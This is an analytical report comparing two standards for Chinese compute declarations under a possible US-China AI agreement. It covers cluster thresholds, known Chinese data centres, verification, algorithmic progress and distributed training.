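# Declaring China's Largest AI Clusters or All Its AI Chips: Two Standards for a Compute Agreement

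## The two kinds of declaration and what an agreement would use them for

The most capable AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips. To limit AI development by treaty, governments would therefore need to know roughly how many of those chips each side has, and where. A compute declaration is a formal statement of that information from one government to another or to an international body ("compute" means computing power). Researchers' proposals suggest two versions for China. In a largest-cluster declaration, China would report only the few installations big enough to train a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability). In a complete inventory, it would account for every AI chip it holds. No agreement of either kind exists, so the evidence on how they would work comes from research proposals, arms control and outside estimates of Chinese computing power.

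### Chips, clusters and how to count them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly vast numbers of multiplications and additions done at once. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Developers train a model by passing a huge body of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. A frontier training run can occupy thousands of accelerators for months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier development. A treaty therefore can't easily cover training chips and ignore the rest.

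A cluster is a group of accelerators with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Ten thousand chips in one hall usually qualify, but the same number spread across fifty cities may not, because the connections between them are slower. The choice between the two standards depends heavily on whether chips spread out like this could still train a frontier model together, which is called distributed training.

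The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number it does each second, in FLOP/s. Since chips differ widely in speed, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with half the H100's speed counts as 0.5. The research group Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk compare chips by peak 8-bit operations per second, of which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15. This measure is rough because peak speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two stocks of chips with the same H100e total can differ in how well they train models.

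An agreement would count chips rather than data or algorithms because data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and the large sites that house them are hard to miss, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so there are few suppliers to watch. This argument about supply is weaker for China than for most countries. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy under licence, while it builds up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Foreign sales records would give little information about chips that China makes for itself.

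### The wording of the two duties

No negotiators have produced text for either standard, but the duties are simple enough to write down. A largest-cluster declaration could rest on a clause like this:

> Each party shall report every cluster of at least *T* H100-equivalents on its territory, and every such cluster abroad that its government, companies or citizens own or rent. For each cluster, it shall give the operator, the location, the number and model of accelerators, the links between them and the power supply. It shall report a new cluster before work there begins, report any major change within thirty days, and renew the whole list every six months. It need not report smaller clusters.

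The size *T* decides almost everything about how the clause would work in practice. An entry under it, with invented details, might look like this:

> Cluster 7. Operator: a cloud company registered in Hangzhou. Site: two adjoining halls in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, coordinates attached. Accelerators: 40,000 of one Chinese model, rated at 0.5 H100e each, 20,000 H100e in total. Links: a single high-speed network across both halls. Power: 45 megawatts. In service since: March. Changes since the last report: none.

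A complete inventory drops the size of the cluster and puts in its place a minimum speed for the chip, here *p*:

> Each party shall report every accelerator on its territory that is faster than *p*, and every such accelerator abroad that its government, companies or citizens own or rent, whatever the size of the site. For each one it shall give the model, serial number, owner and location. It shall report sales, moves, losses and scrapping within thirty days and renew the whole inventory once a year.

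> Accelerator 412,886 is a Chinese chip rated at 0.5 H100e. Its serial number is the one marked by the maker. A university in Wuhan owns it and keeps it in server room 2 of the engineering faculty, in a machine with seven others of the same model. The university bought it new from the maker in June, and it is in use.

The university's machine amounts to 4 H100e, so it would never appear in a largest-cluster declaration. The inventory would still leave out most of the world's processors. MIRI thinks most ordinary computer processors, and most graphics chips made for uses outside data centres, are too weak to need monitoring for now, though states would have to change the threshold for monitoring as algorithms improve.

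The closest proposal in the literature to a complete inventory is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement by MIRI researchers. A coalition led by the US and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban any concentration of more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) outside monitored facilities. This is slightly looser than a full inventory, since the Wuhan machine could lawfully sit outside those facilities. The draft relies only partly on declarations. It combines mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, intelligence gathering, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find chips.

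*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) is closer to the standard of declaring only the largest clusters. It considers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that rules can apply to frontier development without intruding on smaller projects.

### Declaring and verifying

A declaration is only a claim. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Some verification needs no permission, since satellites and intelligence services can show in broad terms what a rival spends on compute and power. The rest is cooperative, with one state trying to prove that it follows the rules and the other examining the proof. Similarly, in the UN board's view, developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside oversight.

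A declaration is correct if what it reports is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that the agreement requires. Suppose inspectors visit the site in Ulanqab and count 40,000 accelerators of the stated model. The entry is correct, but the visit provides almost no evidence about whether a Cluster 8 exists somewhere else. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq checked the material that the government had declared while a weapons programme went ahead out of their sight. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since treated correctness and completeness as separate questions. Baker and colleagues divide the problem for AI in much the same way. They say a verifier has to confirm that compute is being used as declared, account for the rest of the activity at known data centres, and then rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

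A complete declaration means something different under each standard. If *T* is 10,000 H100e, a company with 9,000 in one hall has nothing to report, but omitting that hall from an inventory would be a serious violation. China could therefore comply fully with the narrow standard without the other side learning about much of China's compute. The other side would learn far more under the wide standard, but the inventory would almost never be perfectly accurate, because owners lose, resell and scrap chips and clerks make mistakes. A verifier would have to decide how large a gap in the count to treat as innocent.

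Checking where chips are is easier than checking what they do. The UN board lists the amount and location of compute among the things that outsiders can verify today or in the near future. MIRI thinks that inspectors could begin counting chips in data centres almost immediately, given physical access. Harack and colleagues say that rules on the computations themselves cannot be verified now, but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Both kinds of declaration mostly require the easier check, but finding out whether a declared cluster is training a forbidden model requires the harder one.

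The two declarations also differ in how much they reveal. The UN board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal other strategic information. This is a bigger problem for an inventory, which would have to include the chips held by the armed forces and intelligence services, however few they have.

### China's national computing network

China already has a state programme to coordinate its data centres, which could be mistaken for the beginnings of an inventory. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, leads the programme together with the National Data Administration, which it oversees. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works on technical standards, and the state telecoms companies supply much of the fibre and many of the data centres. The programme is built around a 2022 plan, "East Data, West Computing",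 which named eight hub regions. Four surround big centres of demand (Beijing, the Yangtze delta, the Hong Kong and Guangdong area, and Chengdu with Chongqing), and four lie in provinces with cheaper power or land (Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou). Fast lines between the hubs, and platforms that match customers to spare capacity, are meant to let work from the crowded east run in the west.

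The programme steers construction and helps data centres sell computing time, so officials need to know what capacity is on offer much more than they need each chip's serial number and owner. Some capacity is also outside the hubs. In 2023, planners aimed for the hub regions to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, which left room for up to 40% elsewhere. A data centre inside a hub can also keep all its chips for its owner's use instead of offering them through a shared platform.

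Four kinds of compute can therefore lie outside the network. A private company that trains its own models on its own chips has little reason to rent them out. The armed forces have good reason to keep their chips off a civilian system. Owners of smuggled chips may avoid any record that could lead American investigators to their suppliers. Finally, a domestic network doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent or own in other countries. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reports that the rules aim to stop China from using American technology through overseas data centres.

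### Four purposes for an agreement

The better standard depends on the agreement's purpose. The least demanding purpose is advance notice of training. In a scheme the UN board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that supply computing power would check for that notice before granting access. At first, this would apply only to large training runs. A list of the largest clusters suits this scheme well because it shows where those runs could take place.

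An agreement might instead cap the number of FLOP used in any training run. A verifier would then have to consider every site where a run above the cap could happen. The number of such sites depends on how high the cap is and how well distributed training works. Researchers disagree on the second point. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that governance must reach small data centres too. MIRI warns that monitoring large data centres gives would-be cheats a reason to spread a training run across many smaller ones. Separately, it recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres train no AI and because the chip supply chain has narrow bottlenecks that make it easier to secure.

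A halt is stricter still. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models already public in 2025 are estimated to have exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Their limit on unmonitored chips is so low because even a few chips can reach these thresholds. Sixteen H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, enough to reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A list of the largest clusters would therefore miss nearly every site the agreement would need to monitor.

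Finally, the two sides could agree to cap the total compute that each may hold, much as some arms treaties limit warheads. A list of large clusters cannot establish that total, so a cap would need an inventory of all AI chips, or at least an estimate of the whole stock that both sides accept.

### Where the talks stand

US-China talks are still far from any of this. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks then in preparation as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. The US trade representative,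 Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, although they are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced an agreement on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The White House announced the same measures using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but did not define an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, added that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. His objection would apply most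 strongly to an international inspectorate, which two governments would not need in order to exchange declarations.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for the technology to stay under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open. No public account of the November round of the AI dialogue had appeared by early December.

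Neither government is known to have proposed compute declarations. The push for verification comes from outside government. In July, leading figures at the major AI developers asked Washington to support work on tools to pace automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) links that request to verification between the two countries. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western scholars published a joint paper on the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and concludes that arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

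## Which clusters can run frontier training

A largest-cluster declaration needs a threshold, *T*, the cluster size at which China would have to start reporting. The right threshold depends on how much computing the training runs that worry the parties use and how long a developer might wait for one to finish.

### From a training run to a cluster size

Four quantities determine the compute in a training run:

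> training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A 100-day training run at that utilisation therefore needs about 290 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP, 2,900 to reach 10^25, and 145,000 to reach 5 × 10^26.

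The largest publicly known training run, for Grok 4, is of that last size. Epoch AI estimates that the model, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Newer models have probably used more, but developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can't say how much more. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, enough to occupy 1.45 million H100s for 100 days. One existing site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, is that large, with 1.475 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate.

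The 100 days is only a convention. Over a full year, 40,000 H100s could finish a run the size of Grok 4's. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), the analyst Ryan Cunningham estimates that a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 81,000 of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, to finish in 30 days, but only 27,000 to finish in 90. Companies in a race have good reason to hurry, but a government project with no product to launch might not, so *T* has to be well below the cluster size a company would choose.

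The number format affects how many chips a developer needs almost as much as the training time does. The calculation above assumes 16-bit numbers, while H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. A developer who trains in 8-bit at the same utilisation therefore needs about half as many chips: 73,000 for a run like Grok 4's, 1,500 for 10^25 FLOP and 150 for 10^24. This matters for China because DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format called FP8. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no built-in support for FP8, but the 950 series does, so two Chinese clusters with the same H100e total could take quite different times to train the same model.

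Other errors run the opposite way. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation in a well-tuned run on about 6,000 chips, below the 40% assumed here. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of a 950DT but delivers eight to ten times as much in frontier training, once communication delays and failures are included. H100e totals therefore probably overstate what Huawei clusters can do. A cautious verifier would still assume 8-bit training at decent utilisation, because setting *T* too high could miss a cluster that matters.

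### Limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four name a compute limit. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts each limit into a cluster size. For limits on the size of a run, it assumes 40% utilisation for 100 days.

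| Proposal | Rule | H100s, 16-bit | H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 1–2 |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban runs above 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 150 |
| Scher and colleagues | No more than 16 H100e at an unmonitored site | – | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban runs above 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,500 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | License runs above 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,500 |
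| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban runs above 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 150,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | License clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 50 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Aguirre | License clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 500 |
| Aguirre | Ban clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The compute thresholds in proposed bans on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because their proponents disagree about what is dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to stop development at a level below that of models that are already public, while a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed Grok 4.

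The limits in FLOP/s are closer to what a largest-cluster declaration needs, because *T* is also a speed. They are much tighter than the accompanying limits on training runs. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' ceiling would need about eight years to reach the 10^27 FLOP that they forbid, and one at Aguirre's would need about 290 days. That leaves time for someone to notice a violation, which a negotiator would lose by taking *T* straight from the 10^27 row, at 150,000 or 290,000 H100s.

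### The largest known Chinese clusters

The largest known Chinese site is Huawei's in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The table lists other sites whose size is public. The chip counts come from the sources discussed below the table, and most of the conversions to H100e are rough.

| Owner and site | Chips | Size (H100e) | Status | Basis |
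|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei (Hebei) | Nvidia H20, assumed | 32,000 | Operating | Satellite images |
| Meituan, place unpublished | Over 50,000, probably Ascend 910B or similar | About 17,000 | Has trained a large model | Company statement, plausible on checking |
| DeepSeek, place unpublished | 16,000 Huawei Ascend | 8,000–13,000, depending on the model | Allocated to DeepSeek | Leaked transcript |
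| China Unicom, Sanjiangyuan (Qinghai) | 22,832 of several Chinese makes | 1,800–3,500 | Contracts signed by 2025 | Trade press and state television |
| Alibaba and China Telecom, Shaoguan (Guangdong) | 10,000 Alibaba Zhenwu | About 1,200 | Operating | Company announcement |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab (Inner Mongolia) | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Planned | Unnamed sources |
| Various firms, Xinjiang and Qinghai | 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 | 80,500 in the main concentration | Planned | Press report on official approvals |

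Even the best-documented entry is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) tracks the site's construction through satellite images detailed enough to show snow in the fans of cooling units that were evidently not running. It infers from the cooling equipment that the site has 169 megawatts of power for computers. The images can't show which chips use that power, so Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's H20, a slow chip designed to meet American export rules. A separate Epoch AI table lists the site at 130,000 H100e, four times the capacity estimated with H20s. The most likely explanation is that the table is based on different chips. One figure would put Zhangbei above a threshold of 100,000 H100e and the other far below it, which is a good argument for having China declare the chip model.

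Meituan, a food-delivery company, announced in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether Meituan's figures were consistent, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on over 35 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.0 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). Meituan also said that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and the 950 series, so the chips were probably the older 910B or something similar.

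At 30% utilisation, 50,000 chips of that class, each roughly a third as fast as an H100, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days without interruption. Cunningham's base case is 33 days, which leaves room for failures and restarts. The claim is therefore plausible, although Meituan has not published the actual duration or utilisation. Chip counts alone can be misleading. The formula gave 2,900 H100s for a run of this size, but Meituan used seventeen times as many chips because they were slower, worked less efficiently and finished in a third of the time.

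DeepSeek's plan is larger and less certain. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building. Epoch AI rates the 950DT at about half an H100 in 8-bit operations, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100e. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Supply is the obvious obstacle, because a shortage of advanced memory could hold 950DT output to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026 and filling the order could take more than a year, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*.

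DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them, but an agreement could not safely exempt the site on those grounds. If the chips had fast enough links between them, 160,000 of them working in 8-bit at 30% utilisation would complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about 120 days. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company already had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that these could handle its current inference and much of the later stages of training, but he finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the main training run of its V4 model.

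Evidence for the remaining sites is thinner. Quartz (2026) bases its report that the Shaoguan cluster has opened on an announcement by Alibaba's cloud unit. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025) says that state television showed a table of the chips at Sanjiangyuan, which included models from Alibaba, Huawei and the start-up Biren. The total of 22,832 chips comes from a weaker source, BestHub's *Alibaba’s PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800*, which says they provide 3,479 petaflops (3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s) but doesn't name the number format. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* repeats another Bloomberg report about the 39 data centres planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai. American rules restrict sales of Hopper chips to China, so approval to build the data centres is weak evidence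 that anyone will fill them.

It is also unclear whether Sanjiangyuan should count as one cluster. Cunningham points out that chips from different makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, so an operator can't simply join them for one tightly coordinated run. The site may be three or four small clusters in one place. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. A treaty would probably do better to count whole sites, as Epoch AI does, because inspectors can see a building more easily than they can establish what its cables would allow, though the list would then include some sites that can't run frontier training.

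### How many sites a declaration would cover

The number of known sites and the size of the run that could go undeclared both depend heavily on *T*. The second column below assumes a cluster just under the threshold, training in 8-bit at 40% utilisation.

| *T* (H100e) | Run possible below it in 100 days | Known Chinese sites above it, operating | Most sites China's chips could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
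| 100,000 | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | None, or 1 on the higher figure for Zhangbei | About 20 |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 or 4 | About 200 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | At least 6 | About 2,000 |

The last column divides China's stock of roughly 2 million H100e by the threshold cluster size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which China accounts for 1.12 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make another 880,000 in 2026. The total excludes smuggled chips and the 2026 output of other Chinese makers. China certainly doesn't put all its chips into clusters of exactly the threshold size, so the real numbers of clusters are lower, perhaps much lower.

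If the threshold were 100,000 H100e, China would probably have nothing to declare. Epoch AI's pages on individual sites put both Horinger and Zhangbei below that size, although its separate table lists Zhangbei at 130,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Horinger to pass 100,000 by early 2028. The same threshold would cover more than twenty American sites on Epoch AI's list. The United States would make nearly all the declarations, and would still receive none for Chinese clusters that could match the compute of the largest known training run within a few months.

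At a threshold of 10,000, the known clusters are Horinger, Zhangbei and Meituan's, plus DeepSeek's existing chips if they are 910Cs and all in one place. Others very likely exist, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. A reasonable guess is that China has between five and a few dozen such sites, but no public count supports a more exact figure.

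Outsiders know little about clusters below that size. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about a megawatt, and the estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten use imply that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of all kinds worldwide draw at least that much, though the estimates probably leave out many Chinese ones. How many of these data centres hold AI chips is unknown. Yet an agreement that capped runs at 10^25 FLOP would need *T* to be around 1,000, since a cluster of 10,000 H100e can reach the cap in about two weeks.

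### Why a fixed threshold ages

Whatever cluster size the parties chose, a cluster of that size could train a more capable model a few years later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, a model that takes 2,900 H100s to train today would take about 360 in two years. It would take about 100 at the fast end of the range and nearly 900 at the slow end.

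More recent models suggest that progress has not slowed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Western commentators have called it a frontier-class model, and Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure for Grok 4 a year earlier. Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens, so the estimate uses LongCat's 35 trillion and could be off by several times. Even then, the compute needed would have fallen at least as fast as in the older trend.

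A threshold set in H100e adjusts for faster chips, whereas one set as a number of chips would not. Huawei's published plans imply that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will be four times as fast as the Ascend 950. But newer chips also use less power for the same work. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that computing per watt in leading systems improved by 34% a year. If that continued, a cluster of 10,000 H100e, which draws ten megawatts now, would draw a little over two if built in five years. China would still have to report it, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether China had complied.

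Which clusters can run frontier training also depends on what counts as training. After the main run, known as pre-training, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the compute goes into producing answers, which separate copies of the model can do with little communication between them, so inference clusters such as the one DeepSeek plans suit this work well. Cunningham also notes that the final pre-training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. A limit on the size of that run does not cover the rest, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

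Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. An inference cluster that seems unimportant when the parties sign the agreement could therefore be important a few years later.

As the threshold becomes less protective, it also covers more clusters. The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass that level, in February 2025, and projects that around 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number of clusters above the threshold would grow in a similar way, so a declaration meant for a handful of exceptional sites would gradually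 come to include ordinary ones.

### Letting the threshold follow the frontier

One remedy is to define *T* relative to the largest cluster in the world. Pilz and colleagues used a similar rule for their dataset, which includes only systems with at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. A 1% threshold based on Colossus 2 would be about 14,750 H100e, low enough to include Horinger, Zhangbei and probably Meituan's cluster. The list would stay short because the threshold would rise as the largest cluster grew.

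The 1% threshold would rise quickly, though. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A year from now the threshold would be about 48,000 H100e, and Zhangbei would drop off the list. After about eighteen months, American construction would have pushed the threshold above the present size of every known Chinese site, so China would not have to report any of them unless they grew. The largest cluster that could go unreported would be about three times as large after one year. On the eight-month estimate, algorithms would also be about three times as efficient by then, so that cluster's effective compute would be about nine times as great.

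Each side could instead report its ten largest clusters, whatever their size. That would keep China on the list and wouldn't need constant recalculation, but the eleventh cluster might be almost as large as the tenth, and nobody outside would know.

Both designs give adequate advance notice of who is training at the frontier. For a cap or a halt, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the threshold must fall over time, because algorithmic progress lowers the compute that a dangerous capability requires. At the estimated halving time of eight months, a threshold of 10,000 H100e would have to fall to 1,250 after two years and to about 160 after four. By then China would be reporting machines that fill a few racks, and declaring its largest clusters would differ little from declaring all its chips.

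## Whether many small clusters can do the work of a large one

All of these thresholds are based on the assumption that a training run happens inside one cluster. If a developer could split a run among several smaller clusters with little loss, China could report every site above *T* and still carry out large runs without the other side knowing. This is the main technical objection to declaring only the largest clusters. Its strength depends on how much data must pass between sites.

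### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide a training run is by data. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, which lists a small change to each parameter that would improve the model. The sites exchange gradients, average them, make the same change to every copy and move on to the next batch. In an ordinary run, chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

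A gradient holds one number per parameter, so larger models have to send more data in each exchange. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

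Developers can work around this by building faster links or by exchanging updates less often. Faster links mostly require money. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a network linking 23 sites with 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, for a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's. Each exchange would take under a quarter of a second, compared with five seconds of computing, so training would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has built anything so large, but Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

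Every site in that sketch would draw at least 300 megawatts, so even a high threshold would cover all of them. Fast links between giant sites therefore pose little problem for a largest-cluster declaration, as long as each entry lists the other sites the cluster is connected to.

Less frequent exchange is a bigger problem, because it could let much smaller sites work together over ordinary connections. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes. Merging every hundred steps cuts total traffic a hundredfold. Later versions spread the exchange over time and compress the data. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the merged model is somewhat worse than one trained at a single site with the same compute, and the gap grows with the number of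 copies. From published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites implies that training would need six times as much compute for the same result.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run so far over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. They repeatedly computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. The finished model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the conventional way on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distributed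 training on performance.

Google's experiments are better controlled. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was about as fast as in a single data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as with the conventional method over the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in the accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, acknowledge that the second comparison is "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth.

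| Run | Parameters | Sites | Links | Speed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 megabits a second down, 110 up | Computing 94.5% of the time | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Google's test, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in 4 regions | 2–5 gigabits a second | About the same as in one data centre | Not published |
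| Grok 4, 2025, for comparison | Not published | Conventional run | – | – | 5 × 10^26 |

The speeds in the table measure how busy the chips were. They don't account for any loss in model quality from copies drifting apart. Google found little or no loss in quality with eight groups of chips, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. In its main comparison, the distributed model averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks and the conventional one averaged 64.4%. With 16 groups, a small model's average on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 33.6, while its average on text tasks held steady.

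Similar scores don't rule out a moderate penalty, though. In the same paper, giving a small model ten times as much training text raised its average text score by about seven points. At that rate, losing a third of the compute would lower the score by about one point, which is hard to tell from the variation between runs. Google's results and Epoch AI's estimate of a 1.5-fold penalty at eight sites may therefore both be roughly right.

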